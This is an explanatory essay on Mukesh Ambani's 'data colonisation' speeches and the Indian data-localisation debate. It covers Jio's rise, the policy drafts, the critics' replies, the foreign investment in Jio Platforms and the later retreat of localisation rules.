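# Mukesh Ambani's "data colonisation" argument and Reliance's case for Indian data sovereignty

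## Reliance, Jio and the phrase "data is the new oil", 2016 to 2018

Mukesh Ambani is the chairman and managing director of Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate with businesses in oil refining, petrochemicals, retail and telecoms. In December 2018 he began to speak of "data colonisation", his term for foreign companies controlling and profiting from Indians' data, and to back rules that would keep the data in India. He had a stake in the outcome because Reliance's telecom business, Jio, had about 280 million subscribers by then, and their use of its network produced the kind of data in dispute. His argument grew out of an earlier, more optimistic slogan, "data is the new oil". It has since recurred in a dispute over storage laws, the sale of stakes in Jio to American technology companies and, by 2026, a Reliance programme of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country keeps under its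 own control.

### Reliance and Jio

Reliance made its money from oil. Ambani had run the group's first telecoms venture in the early 2000s, but a feud with his younger brother Anil split the family business, leaving Mukesh with energy and Anil with communications. Mukesh returned to telecoms in 2010, when Reliance bought Infotel Broadband on the day that company won nationwide radio spectrum. By August 2016 he was betting at least $20 billion on Jio, according to *Indian Tycoon Goes From Drilling Oil to Mining Data* (2016), a Reuters profile published by Fortune. The rest of the group could afford it. Reliance Industries' *Record Quarterly Consolidated Revenue of ₹171,336 Crore* (2019) reported sales of $24.6 billion for the last quarter of 2018, with record operating earnings in petrochemicals, retail and digital services.

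Jio opened to the public on 5 September 2016. In its launch release, Reliance Jio (2016) offered unlimited 4G data, domestic calls and messaging free until the end of December. Prices had already begun to fall. Bharti Airtel, then India's largest wireless provider, had cut its prepaid data tariffs by more than 40% in the last days of August, after halving them a month earlier. Jio still charged very little after the free period ended. The older operators accused it of using its wealth to create a monopoly, and Mobile World Live reported that the price war had hurt the profits of Airtel and Vodafone Idea.

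Jio grew quickly, reaching more than 128 million users a year after launch, and in October 2018 Reliance Jio (2018) announced that it had passed 250 million. According to company figures in HDFC Securities' *Reliance Jio* (2019), it had 160.1 million subscribers in December 2017 and 280.1 million in December 2018, nearly 24% of the Indian market by subscribers. Its share of broadband subscribers was far larger. The regulator's count for December 2018, reported by Gizbot, showed that Jio had more broadband subscribers than its four nearest rivals combined, including Vodafone Idea with 107.9 million and Airtel with 100.3 million.

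### Two meanings of "data"

Mobile customers use "data" to mean the internet allowance they buy, measured in gigabytes. Advertisers and privacy lawyers use it to mean records about people, such as where they go, what they buy and whom they message. Internet access resembles oil as a fuel that everyone needs and somebody has to supply cheaply, while records resemble it as a raw material that is worth little until somebody extracts and refines it.

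Ambani was using the slogan before the 2017 speeches that made it familiar. In March 2016 he told FICCI Frames, a media-industry conference, that "data is the new oil, and intelligent data is the new petrol". In the full speech, published in Adgully's *Reliance Jio entails investment of over Rs 150,000 crore* (2016), the line comes in a passage on the coming abundance of songs and videos, which he expected to make "intelligent analytics the need of the hour". Petrol is refined oil, so the second half of the line suggests he meant records and their analysis. The Reuters reporters read it that way, writing that Jio could give Reliance unprecedented access to data on how millions of Indians "eat, shop, and have fun". A senior Reliance executive told them that what one could do with deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of traffic as it crosses a network, was "mind-boggling".

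In his public speeches of 2017, however, Ambani used "data" mainly to mean internet access. In February he told the leadership forum of Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry, that data was the "oxygen of digital life" and that no Indian should go short of it in quantity, quality or affordability, as Governance Now's *Data is oxygen of digital life* (2017) reported. The shortage he described was of connections, which poor and rural Indians lacked, since people don't run short of records about themselves. But he also spoke of data as information that people produce. He called it "the new natural resource", one that takes "a lot of people to generate and use", and counted India's 1.3 billion people as a natural blessing in that respect. According to Business Insider India's *Data is the new oil and Indians shouldn't have scarcity of it*, he added that raw data "has to be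 processed".

Ambani emphasised access much more plainly at the first India Mobile Congress in Delhi on 27 September 2017. Business Today's *Data is the new oil and India doesn't need to import it* (2017) took its headline from his remark about the new oil that "India does not need to import it". He said India had data "in super abundance" and "we have to ensure every Indian has access to it". The last clause makes sense only if "it" is internet service. The rest of the speech, which TelecomLead's *#IMC2017* (2017) printed in condensed form, supports this reading. Ambani said the mobile market was "overflowing with data" and the industry had built a "digital circulatory system" to carry data to everyone, down to the remotest village. India buys most of its crude oil abroad, whereas its own networks could supply all the gigabytes its people wanted. The reading is still uncertain, because Ambani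 also called data "a new source of value", which fits records at least as well as gigabytes.

In February Ambani had also argued for openness. He told the Nasscom audience that the world might want to build walls, but that India should stay "open and connected" and would overcome the security and privacy problems that arose. He meant walls against trade and migration, and was not taking a position on data law. Donald Trump had just taken office, and the industry Ambani was addressing depended on selling services to foreign clients. He even called Trump "a blessing in disguise" who might turn Indian talent towards problems at home. Still, he was warning against barriers in general at this point, though he would soon ask for one on the export of data.

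Ambani's public language about data changed late in 2018. *India has pole-vaulted into global leadership in mobile broadband* (Ambani, 2018), his keynote to a computing conference shortly before Diwali, still dealt with cheap access and "digital abundance". It did not discuss who owns Indians' data or the foreign companies that hold it. By December he was speaking of data as records about people, which changed the meaning of the slogan "data is the new oil". If data means access, customers need more of it, and a cheap network of the kind Reliance was selling is the remedy. Once data means records, those customers are its source, and a country that produces so much of it has to ask who is taking it away.

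### What data localisation can and cannot settle

The policy most closely tied to that worry is data localisation, a legal requirement to store data about a country's residents on servers inside that country. Rishab Bailey and Smriti Parsheera, technology-policy researchers at a public-finance institute in New Delhi, define two forms in their October 2018 working paper, *Data localisation in India*. The strict form, "exclusive retention", confines the data to domestic servers, while the weaker form, "data mirroring", requires only that one copy stay in the country, so other copies can be sent abroad. Some writers use "data localisation" for any limit on cross-border transfers, such as a duty to get the individual's consent first.

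Jio had asked for localisation more than a year before Ambani spoke of colonisation. In August 2017 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) opened a consultation on privacy and the ownership of data. Jio's reply is undated, but it cites a Supreme Court ruling of 24 August and the consultation closed in early November, so Jio made its request around the time Ambani told the Mobile Congress that India need not import data. Reliance Jio (2017) urged TRAI to curb cross-border transfers by "mandating localized hosting of data". In some passages the demand covers all personal data and in others only sensitive data, which firms should store and process on servers "located in India only".

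Jio argued on legal grounds that Indian authorities have little jurisdiction over a company with no presence in the country, that police inquiries stall when the evidence is abroad, and that a foreign government can compel a firm on its own soil to hand over Indians' data. It pointed to Russia, China and Indonesia as countries that already had such rules. Its complaint was directed at device makers, cloud companies and "over-the-top" services, the apps for messaging, calls and video that run over a telecom network without a telecom licence. Jio said telecom operators were already adequately regulated. This had some basis, because the standard telecom licence barred operators from sending subscribers' user or accounting information out of India, except for roaming and billing. For the same reason, the proposal would have added little to Jio's own burden while placing a considerable one on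 its unlicensed competitors.

Jio also wanted an exemption for anonymised data, meaning records stripped of whatever identifies the person. It argued that firms should be free to process and share such data without consent, and that the government should let the private sector "build models" around it. Other respondents told TRAI that complete anonymisation is not achievable, and cited two academic papers on how to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data sets. TRAI was more wary of telecom operators than Jio was. In its subsequent recommendations, *Privacy, Security and Ownership of the Data in the Telecom Sector* (2018), it noted that operators control the "pipes" and, with growing computing power, may be increasingly able to analyse what flows through them.

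Jio's filing shows how easily four separate questions are confused: where data is stored, who may use it, who owns it and who profits from it. A localisation rule directly governs only where data is stored. Using data requires both permission and practical ability, so the Indian police cannot read a file on a server in Mumbai if they have neither a legal order nor the key to decrypt it. TRAI usefully distinguished ownership, which it treated as a proprietary right, from "control", the competence to take decisions about the data. It concluded that users own their personal data while the companies holding it are "mere custodians", a phrase that BloombergQuint's *People Should Have Right To Their Data, Not Companies, Says TRAI* (2018) highlighted. Some respondents doubted that property was the right model for something anyone can copy without limit.

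Profit has the least to do with where data is stored. An American company could rent space in an Indian data centre, obey the strictest localisation law and keep all its advertising revenue. An Indian company could sell analyses of its customers' behaviour without foreign involvement. Under Jio's own scheme, customers would have had strong rights over their identifiable records, but Jio would have been free to make money from the anonymised version. Kovacs and Ranganathan ask "Who, ultimately, benefits?" of Indian claims to sovereignty over data in *Data sovereignty, of whom?*, and a rule about where servers are located does not answer that question.

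### Indian policy by December 2018

Indian policy started from *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, the ruling that Jio had cited. Nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously that the constitution protects a right to privacy as part of the right to life and personal liberty. The state may limit this right for purposes such as national security or the prevention of crime, but it needs a law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. The judgment gave the government a reason to write a data protection law and a standard that a localisation rule might fail. Bailey and Parsheera thought the state could struggle to explain why milder measures, such as contractual safeguards for data sent abroad, would not be enough.

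Only one broad new localisation rule was in force by the end of 2018, and it was a strict one. On 6 April, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, ordered every payment system operator to store all its payment data "only in India", including the full details of each transaction. For payments with a foreign leg, operators could also keep data on that leg abroad. They had six months to comply and had to report by 15 October. In *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), the bank explained that not all operators kept their data in India and that proper monitoring required "unfettered supervisory access" to it. A few days before the order took effect, 64 of the 80 affected providers had reportedly complied, while large card companies were among those still working to comply.

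Bailey and Parsheera argue that storing payment data in India would not by itself let the Reserve Bank read it. Payment companies encrypt their data, partly because the Reserve Bank tells banks to do so, and an inspector with access to a server would still need the company's help to read it. The bank already had statutory powers to demand information from payment operators, and it cited no case in which foreign storage had defeated such a demand. It had also held no public consultation. Perhaps their strongest point is that requiring a copy in India might have given supervisors the same access as banning copies elsewhere. The order also did not specify whether companies could process payments abroad. The bank did not settle that until June 2019, when it allowed foreign processing on condition that the company brought the data back to India within a day and deleted it abroad, as Scroll.in's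 *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India* reported.

The draft Personal Data Protection Bill reached much further. A committee of experts under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, submitted it to the government on 27 July 2018. It combined the two forms of localisation by requiring companies to keep at least one live copy of all personal data in India and to store and process "critical" personal data only there. The government would decide which data was critical, considering strategic interests and the needs of law enforcement, and could exempt particular countries or sectors from the limits on transfer. The committee also argued that a large store of data in India would help to build an Indian artificial intelligence industry. *The Data Protection Report* (2018), a commentary on the legal blog IndiaCorpLaw, accepted that localisation might help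 AI but warned of harm to cloud computing and connected devices, which depend on data crossing borders. Two of the committee's ten members dissented from the localisation mandate, and by October 2019 the government reportedly wanted to weaken it.

Of these measures, the draft e-commerce policy was the closest to Ambani's later theme. A government task force had prepared the draft, which leaked shortly after the Srikrishna report. It would have required companies to store data only in India if Indian users generated it on shopping sites, social media or search engines, or if connected devices collected it in public spaces. Shopping, social media and search were the main businesses of the large American internet companies. Industry would get about two years to adjust, and the government would offer tax and customs benefits for data centres and improve the power supply. At the end of October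 2018, press reports suggested that the government might reconsider the policy, and it was still unsettled when Ambani took up the subject in December.

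## The "data colonisation" speeches and the first replies, 2018 and 2019

### From Mumbai to Gandhinagar

Ambani raised the subject on 19 December 2018 at the Republic Summit in Mumbai, a conference run by the television channel Republic TV. "Data colonisation is as bad as the previous forms of colonisation," he said, according to the Press Trust of India report in The Week. He said freedom in data was as precious as the freedom India won in 1947. He wanted Indian data "controlled and owned by Indian people", not by companies, "especially global corporations". He said a decentralised world of equals was better than one where a few people hold power, and he expected this to set India apart from China in the long run.

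Much of the Mumbai speech was about the individual. Ambani said an Indian's data "does not belong to a corporation, whether it be Indian or global". He compared a company that holds data to a bank that holds a customer's 100 rupees. The bank, he said, can't "gamble on the stock market" with the money, keep the winnings and consider itself honest because it returned the 100 rupees. He applied the rule to himself, saying that if he used or monetised someone's data in any way, "I have to transparently share with you the gains". He also said small merchants and large businesses should own their data on the same terms.

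On 18 January 2019 Ambani returned to the theme at Vibrant Gujarat, an investment summit in Gandhinagar that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had inaugurated. Several sentences were nearly the same as in his Mumbai speech, but the appeal to Mahatma Gandhi was new. The News Minute's *Mukesh Ambani calls for movement against data colonisation* (2019) reports that he paid homage to Gandhi in the year of his 150th birth anniversary and recalled his movement against political colonisation. He said Indians now had to "collectively launch a new movement against data colonisation". In Mumbai he had said only that "necessary steps will have to be taken", without saying who should take them. This time he addressed Modi directly and said he was sure the prime minister would make this "one of the principal goals" of Digital India, the government's technology programme.

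Ambani also changed who would get the wealth back, from "Indian wealth back to India" in Mumbai to "Indian wealth back to every Indian" in Gandhinagar. The later wording sounds more generous to individuals, but the passages that gave them a claim, the bank comparison and the duty to share gains, do not appear in reports of the Gujarat speech by The News Minute, The Week (2019) or Firstpost's *Vibrant Gujarat Summit 2019* (2019). Firstpost belongs to Network18, which Reliance controls, but the other two outlets do not. Reporters may have cut the passages. Ambani did repeat his line about "corporates, especially global corporations", so he had not excused Indian companies altogether.

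In the quoted parts of both speeches, Ambani talks about control and ownership and does not mention servers. Reporters connected his words to data localisation, describing him as backing the authorities who wanted companies to store data in India. That was a fair inference, because Jio had asked the telecom regulator for such a rule in 2017. But his argument depends on treating control, ownership and storage as the same thing.

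### The argument in steps

Taken together, the speeches contain an argument with five steps:

1. Data is wealth.
2. Data about a person or a business belongs to that person or business, and not to any company.
3. A company that holds the data is like a bank holding a customer's money, so it must share whatever it earns from it.
4. Foreign companies hold much of Indians' data and keep the earnings.
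5. India must therefore bring the control and ownership of its data home.

Ambani's bank comparison is unclear because his phrase "fixed deposit locker" combines two services that banks sell separately. A bank may not touch what a customer puts in a locker, but it may lend out a fixed deposit, and it owes the depositor only the agreed interest, however well the loans turn out. If data is like the contents of a locker, a company can't use it without permission. If it is like a deposit, the company can use it in exchange for a fixed return, and Google could reply that it already provides that return through free search and email. Ambani's own rule, a share of the gains, resembles an investment fund more than either.

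It would also be hard to carry out, because someone would have to work out how much each person's records had contributed to a company's profit. The sums might be small. In August 2018 the technology news site FactorDaily put Google's Indian business at about $1.2 billion. If Google had given all of it to India's 1.3 billion people, each would have received about 92 cents. This excludes the value of Indian data to Google's products elsewhere, which nobody has measured.

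The larger difficulty is the last step in the argument. If data belongs to the individual and every company must share the gains from it, the remedy is a legal right that individuals can enforce against any company, Indian or foreign. A localisation rule creates no such right, and Amazon could obey it and still keep the profit from its Indian shoppers. If an Indian retailer won those shoppers, the profit would go to its shareholders rather than to the shoppers.

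Ambani's conclusion follows only if Indian companies share their gains voluntarily or are legally required to. The reports of the two speeches mention neither such a law nor a Reliance scheme to pay Jio's subscribers. Jio's 2017 filing had asked for freedom to process anonymised data without consent, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to share the gains from using data "in any way".

*Data protectionism* (2019), an editorial in the financial daily Business Standard, congratulated Ambani for raising the question of ownership and agreed that data belongs to the people it describes, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that owners can sell to whomever they like, so an Indian who is offered a better price or service by a foreign company should be free to accept, subject to some limits for national security. It called Ambani's line between Indian and global companies "somewhat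 self-serving" and warned against a digital "Bombay Club", a reference to a group of industrialists who sought protection from foreign competition in the 1990s.

The editorial overstates how orderly the market for data is, because hardly anyone negotiates with Google over their data. In *CIS Response to Call for Stakeholder Comments*, Sinha, Basu and colleagues (2019), writing for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research non-profit, cited research showing that people tire of consent requests and agree without fully understanding them. They wanted enforceable rights to see, correct and move one's data, and to object to its use. Such rights would do more to advance Ambani's second and third steps than localisation or free trade would.

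### The case for localisation without the promise of ownership

There are better arguments for localisation than Ambani's, and they do not depend on giving anyone a share of the profits. The best is probably jurisdiction, which Jio had raised in 2017, because a court can act on equipment that is in India. The Reserve Bank justified localisation on the closely related ground of supervision. For some purposes, though, requiring companies to keep an office and a legal representative in India might work as well.

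Bargaining power is harder to assess. A government that controls access to hundreds of millions of users can ask companies, or other states in trade talks, for something in return. Mishra writes in *Data as a national asset* that a parliamentary committee later used this argument to defend localisation, along with national security, privacy and jobs in data centres. Localisation rules can also provoke retaliation. Sinha and colleagues supported India's resistance to rich countries' demands at the World Trade Organization, but still worried that localisation would become "a thorn" in trade relations with Europe and the United States.

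The case for local industry had the most popular appeal. Jagannathan (2019), in *Can India Defeat Tech Colonisation?*, saw Walmart's $16 billion purchase of the online retailer Flipkart in May 2018 as effectively ending the largest Indian challenge in e-commerce. He thought Indian technology could dominate the world only if it first dominated India. Sinha and colleagues agreed that a few companies, most of them foreign, held too much of the market, and that storing data abroad could make local innovation harder. But they pointed to Israel, which had 7,000 start-ups and no policy restricting data flows across its borders. Israel spent 4.3% of its national income on research and development, against India's 0.8%. Israel's example shows that a thriving technology industry can grow without localisation, though it does not show that localisation would fail in India.

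### Ambani's commercial interest

In the Gandhinagar speech, Ambani also announced that Jio and Reliance Retail, the group's chain of more than 9,000 stores, would launch "a unique new commerce platform" for small shopkeepers. It would start with the 1.2 million in Gujarat and extend to more than 30 million nationwide. He gave no dates. He promised to double Reliance's investment and employment in the state over the next decade. ThePrint's *Mukesh Ambani fears another colonisation*, a Bloomberg report on the Mumbai speech a month earlier, had already mentioned his plan to take on Amazon and Walmart, Flipkart's new owner.

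In December 2018 the government had made business harder for both by barring foreign-owned e-commerce companies from pressing merchants to sell exclusively on their sites and from selling goods through companies in which they held shares. India already limited foreign-owned companies to running online marketplaces, which connect buyers with independent sellers, whereas Reliance could also sell its own stock online. Reliance's clearest legal advantage over Amazon therefore came from investment law, not data rules. Data localisation would have added to that advantage by raising costs for competitors that ran their systems across several countries.

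C. Raja Mohan, a foreign-policy analyst then at the think tank Carnegie India, thought Ambani was behaving like business leaders everywhere. Mohan (2019), in *Raja Mandala*, his Indian Express column, called Ambani's position "data nationalism" and compared it with the positions of other executives. Jack Ma of Alibaba wanted lower barriers to cross-border e-commerce, which would help his company sell to the world. Tim Cook of Apple was campaigning for an American privacy law, which would hurt Google and Facebook more than Apple because Apple depended less on personal data. Each man described his preference as a public good, Ambani in nationalist terms and Ma in universal ones. Mohan advised Delhi to recognise the competing interests, including those of Indian and foreign capital.

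On Mohan's reading, Ambani's opponents had interests too, so his own interest is no reason to dismiss his argument, but it does raise the question of whether the rules he favours would bind Reliance. A duty to share gains would bind it heavily, while a local storage rule would add little to what Jio's telecom licence already required.

The political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta was more worried. In a 2019 Indian Express column, which the sociologist Mishra summarises, he described a "techno-nationalism" in which people see technology as a tool of national power and large companies as the means of delivering it. Reliance becomes a national icon to rival the West's Amazon and China's Alibaba, and its growth becomes a national mission. The danger, in Mehta's account, is that criticism of the company starts to look like disloyalty to the country. Mishra illustrates the point with Jio's launch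 advertising, which featured a large photograph of Modi and dedicated the service to his Digital India vision. The advertising shows that Reliance wanted this association, but it isn't evidence of how many Indians accepted it.

### The coal mine in the draft e-commerce policy

On 23 February 2019, five weeks after the Gujarat speech, the government published a new draft of its e-commerce policy, subtitled "India's Data for India's Development". Its language was close to Ambani's. The World Economic Forum's *India wants exclusive rights to the tonnes of data* (2019) quotes a passage claiming that India and its citizens have "a sovereign right to their data" and that foreigners have no more claim to it than to "an Indian coal mine". Scroll.in's *Draft e-commerce policy says data is a national asset* quotes another passage, which calls the country's data "a national asset, that the government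 holds in trust".

The draft called for companies to store data from e-commerce sites in India, with three years to comply. It exempted data collected outside India, commercial data that businesses share under contract, and data flowing through software and cloud services. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019), a company that collected sensitive data in India and stored it abroad could not pass it to a foreign business, or to any third party, even if the customer agreed. The company would also have to give the Indian authorities immediate access on request.

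Like Ambani's speeches, these conditions move from the person's claim over data to the nation's. The drafters wrote that data about an Indian is "his/her own", but an owner who cannot consent to a transfer has lost one of the main powers of ownership. The state held that power and had also reserved access for itself. The coal-mine comparison fits the state's position better than the individual's, because under Indian law a citizen has no personal share in a coal mine that she could sell.

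Ranganathan made a similar criticism in *Submission in response to the draft e‑commerce policy*, written for the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research group. She wrote that the drafters first treated data about a group as the group's collective property, then quickly transferred it to "Indians", meaning Indian companies or state institutions. She called it naive or disingenuous to assume that value gained by Indian companies would reach Indian users. On her reading, large domestic firms would replace large foreign ones as the beneficiaries of the same targeted advertising and credit scoring. She also noted that the drafters' own examples of data sovereignty included a Maori network, in which authority lies with an indigenous people rather than a nation state.

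There is some evidence that Reliance tried to shape the 2018 draft, but not enough to credit Ambani with the coal mine comparison. FactorDaily reported that Reliance executives took part in four of the nine sub-groups of the government's task force and spoke forcefully at a meeting of about 70 people on 30 July 2018. An unnamed executive of a large e-commerce company said they had proposed that data generated in India "shouldn't go out". Amazon, Flipkart and Uber were left out of the discussions. An industry lobbyist told the site that Reliance did not want India to be "colonies of American and Chinese companies", imagery that Ambani later used.

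Most of those sources were anonymous, however, and FactorDaily said the extent of Reliance's influence was unclear. Official records confirm only the outline of the account. A minister told parliament in a written answer, Rajya Sabha's *Special task force to draft National e-Commerce Policy* (2019), that industry was represented on the task force and that its sub-groups had discussed cross-border data flows in June 2018. All this concerns the earlier draft, and the government had backed local storage months before Ambani's speeches.

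The 2019 text also contains ideas that Reliance had reason to dislike. The drafters held that people keep an interest in what companies infer from their data even after the data is anonymised, whereas Jio had asked for anonymised data to be exempt. They also mentioned arguments for a kind of compulsory licence that would make large corporations open their data to other companies. Sinha and colleagues wanted the final policy to go further and put heavier duties on bigger firms, which would have included Reliance, because they feared that large Indian companies would otherwise dominate access to the data.

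### Facebook's reply

Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice-president for global affairs and communications and a former British deputy prime minister, criticised the oil comparison in a speech in New Delhi on 12 September 2019. He said that oil is finite and that people pump, trade and burn it. He thought data was more like water, and likened the global internet to a "great borderless ocean of currents and tides". He argued that data became valuable when it flowed freely and people built services on top of it, and that a country that kept its data at home would turn the ocean into "a still lake".

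News outlets presented this as a direct dispute between Clegg and Ambani. A typical headline was Business Standard's *Facebook counters Mukesh Ambani, says data is not new oil* (2019), on a Press Trust of India report. In the remarks quoted there, Clegg does not name Ambani but refers to "many in India and around the world" who thought of data as oil. The following week, a Business Standard columnist wrote that the headlines had been "only half true".

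Clegg was right that data, unlike oil, is not used up when someone uses it. An Indian company and an American company can hold the same record at the same time. This weakens the idea that foreign companies remove a fixed stock of wealth from India. It is a good argument against banning copies abroad, but a much weaker one against requiring a copy in India. It also does not settle who profits. Clegg himself said the value lies in the algorithms and services that companies build on the data, and Facebook owned some of the largest of those services in India.

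Clegg's other main argument was that India was "locked out" of international arrangements for sharing data on serious crime and terrorism, such as the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, and the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. The CLOUD Act allows the United States to make agreements under which foreign police can seek data directly from American companies. Clegg urged India to negotiate access instead of drifting further from the United States. This was a serious answer to the complaint that police inquiries stall when the evidence is abroad, and an agreement might well help investigators more than storing data in India would. But localisation can't explain all of India's isolation, because the Budapest Convention had been open for signature since 2001 and India had stayed out of it long before the dispute over storage began.

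Clegg also warned that if India followed China, a third of the world's population would be cut off from the rest of the internet, and smaller countries might copy them. Ambani had also used China as a contrast, presenting Indian control of data as the decentralised alternative to rule by a few. Both men appealed to India's sense of itself as a democracy, though Clegg wanted data to keep moving across borders and Ambani wanted it returned to India.

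Facebook had as much at stake as Reliance. India had 400 million WhatsApp users and more than 328 million Facebook users, and the company wanted to launch payments through WhatsApp, which would bring it under the Reserve Bank's storage rule. Like Google, Amazon, Visa and Mastercard, it had asked for the localisation rules to be relaxed. An opinion writer in the Deccan Herald said that Facebook needed user data to stay freely available because it made its money from that data. The writer also used Clegg's water comparison against him, pointing out that corporations had privatised water supplies in many countries and then charged people for them. Seven months after the speech, Facebook agreed to buy a stake in Ambani's Jio Platforms.

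## Foreign investment in Jio, weaker localisation rules and scholarly criticism, 2019 to 2025

### Facebook and Google buy into Jio

Facebook and Reliance announced their deal on 22 April 2020. According to Reliance Industries' *Facebook to Invest ₹43,574 crore in Jio Platforms for a 9.99% Stake* (2020), Facebook would pay ₹43,574 crore (₹435.74 billion) for the stake in Jio, which Reliance had until then owned outright. In a statement quoted in Udayavani's *Facebook picks up 10% stake in Jio Platform for Rs 43,574 cr*, Facebook gave the figure as $5.7 billion and called itself Jio's largest minority shareholder. Ambani said Reliance was "humbled by the opportunity to welcome Facebook as our long-term partner". He described Jio's purpose as India's "digital sarvodaya", using Gandhi's word for the uplift of all. He had also invoked Gandhi fifteen months earlier, when he called for a movement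 against data colonisation.

Reliance already had a large American partner in Microsoft, with which it was building cloud infrastructure in India, according to an August 2019 press report cited by Kovacs and Ranganathan. On 15 July 2020, Google agreed to pay ₹33,737 crore for 7.73% of Jio Platforms, which brought the total from all investors to ₹152,056 crore, according to the stock-exchange statement reported in Business Standard's *Google to buy 7.73% stake in Jio Platforms*. Fortune (2020) put the total at nearly $20 billion. Ambani told shareholders that Google's investment was strategic as well as financial, and named Facebook, Intel and Qualcomm as his other strategic partners. The Pioneer reported that by the time Google invested, Jio Platforms had sold nearly 33% of itself to 13 investors in 11 weeks. Mishra describes all 13 as international.

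Reliance kept control of Jio Platforms throughout. Its lawyers described Jio Platforms as a "majority-owned subsidiary" in Davis Polk's *Google investment in Reliance Industries’ Jio Platforms unit*. In June 2026, Jio filed a draft prospectus for a planned share sale that showed Reliance with 66.43%, Meta (formerly Facebook) with 9.98% and Google with 7.73%, according to The Week's *Jio Platforms IPO values firm above $130 billion* (2026). A shareholder with a tenth of a company cannot direct it and does not acquire its customers' records by buying the shares. Ambani could therefore say he had kept to his position on control.

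Ambani had also asked for Indian wealth to come back to India, and the share sales are harder to defend on that point. About a third of what Jio pays its owners now goes to foreign investors. At the $131 billion to $137 billion valuation that Jio was seeking in 2026, Meta's stake would be worth about $13 billion, more than twice what Meta paid. Reliance's best answer is that it sold the shares freely, at a price it negotiated, and used the foreign money to build up an Indian company. That is very different from colonial extraction. But an Indian company that buys a service from Google also makes a free bargain, and Reliance has done this too. In *Jio and Google Cloud to Collaborate on 5G Technology* (2021), Reliance Industries announced that its retail business would use Google's cloud infrastructure.

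### JioMart on WhatsApp

The commercial agreement that came with Facebook's investment probably matters more for data than the shares do. JioMart is Reliance's online shopping service for neighbourhood grocers, known as kiranas, and appears to be the "new commerce platform" that Ambani had announced in Gandhinagar. Under the agreement, customers would use WhatsApp to order through JioMart from the nearest kirana, which would deliver to their homes. Reliance said the companies would also support small businesses on WhatsApp.

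Grocery orders can reveal what a household eats, how much it spends, where it lives and which shop it trusts, and a year of them can show when its income rises or falls. Mishra, drawing on reporting in The Caravan magazine, writes that the link gives Meta an opportunity to receive "valuable data on people's needs, retail preferences, and finances". He adds that it could make Reliance more dominant in the food supply chain.

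Meta's opportunity to receive the data does not prove that it did. Reliance Industries did not mention personal data when it announced the agreement, so the announcement did not specify which company would keep the record of an order or what either could do with it. *FB acquires 9.99% of Reliance Jio for US$5.7bn* (2020), on the Indian government's business site IndBiz, reported that WhatsApp and Jio would remain independent, competing where necessary and collaborating elsewhere. But independent companies can still exchange data by contract, and a localisation rule would not stop them.

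The kiranas' position is also uncertain. Ambani said in 2018 that small merchants should own their data on the same terms as individuals. A grocer who joins JioMart may well gain customers, but the platform now stands between the shop and its customers and knows what they buy, which only the grocer knew before.

### The promise to share the gains

The standard Ambani set in his Mumbai speech would have required Reliance to tell users what it earned from their records and give them a share. Reliance said it expected the Facebook partnership to help 60 million small and medium businesses, 120 million farmers and 30 million small merchants, mainly through new opportunities and digital services, but it did not offer Jio's subscribers a share of the proceeds. The Pioneer reported that the investors' money helped Reliance erase its net debt well before its target date of March 2021.

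Facebook's payment works out at about ₹1,120 for each of the 388 million subscribers Jio then had. Facebook was buying into a telecom network and apps as well as a source of data, and the price doesn't show how much was for the data, so this isn't the amount subscribers would have been owed under Ambani's rule.

Reliance could argue that customers had already received their share of the gains through low prices. Jio did make mobile internet much cheaper, and for someone who could not previously afford it, this may be worth more than a small annual payment. But if a cheap service is enough compensation for Jio's users, free search is enough for Google's, and the complaint that foreign companies keep the gains is much weaker.

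### Localisation in retreat

Parliament did not turn the promise into a legal duty, and over the same years the government abandoned most of the storage requirements that Ambani had supported.

The Personal Data Protection Bill that the government introduced in 2019 was already milder than the Srikrishna draft. It required companies to store only "sensitive" personal data in India, rather than a copy of all personal data, though it still confined "critical" data to the country. A joint parliamentary committee defended these clauses, but the government withdrew the bill in August 2022. According to Mishra, the replacement draft of November 2022 dropped the localisation clauses and allowed companies to send data abroad on terms that the government would specify. The version that went to parliament in August 2023 was looser still, allowing companies to send personal data to any country not on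 a government restricted list.

This became the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. It gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data, but no claim on what companies earn from it. It also preserves stricter rules for particular industries, including the Reserve Bank's order on payment data. The government's November 2025 rules under the Act brought back a limited form of localisation. The government can, on a committee's advice, name kinds of personal data that companies it designates as "significant" must not transfer out of India. This power could become a serious restriction or go unused, depending on what the government names.

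Mishra cites press reports that the government retreated in response to a backlash from industry and to make business easier. Activists who spoke to Dutta and Mazumdar for *Our data, ourselves* (2025) thought the government avoided clear rules on localisation because it wanted a partnership with the United States. These explanations are compatible, and neither rests on an inside account of the decision. Ministers had not prepared the public for the retreat. In 2019 Ravi Shankar Prasad, then the minister for information technology, said that Modi would "never compromise on data sovereignty", and India refused to sign a declaration on the free flow of data at that year's G20 summit in Osaka.

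Reliance did not soften its position when the government did. Around the time of the Gandhinagar speech, Jio told the telecom regulator that Indian law enforcement should have full access to Indian users' data, including sensitive data and decryption keys, according to a January 2019 HuffPost India report that Kovacs and Ranganathan cite. This went further than Jio's 2017 request for local hosting. In October 2024 Ambani's son Akash, the chairman of Jio's telecom company, was still arguing that Indian data should stay in Indian data centres and that companies willing to build them should receive incentives.

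Reliance's commercial reason for this position had changed somewhat. In 2019 a storage rule would mainly have raised costs for its foreign competitors. Because Reliance planned to rent out data centres, it also had reason to want those competitors as tenants. Localisation can serve either aim, and seeking tenants requires no hostility to American companies.

### Data colonialism by Indian companies

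The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use a phrase very close to Ambani's, "data colonialism", to criticise something different, the conversion of human life into data for profit. As Kovacs and Ranganathan summarise their argument, companies treat data as a resource that is just lying there, much as colonial powers treated inhabited land as empty. Companies also reorganise everyday life so that they can record it, until people come to see the loss as natural. Couldry and Mejias point out that, unlike the older colonial powers, the companies do this to people in their home countries as well as abroad.

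By this definition, an Indian company can colonise Indians. The slogan "data is the new oil" is part of the problem because it presents people's lives as raw material. Jio's 2017 request to process anonymised data without consent fits the definition well, as does its analysis of its own customers' behaviour, which Kovacs and Ranganathan also mention.

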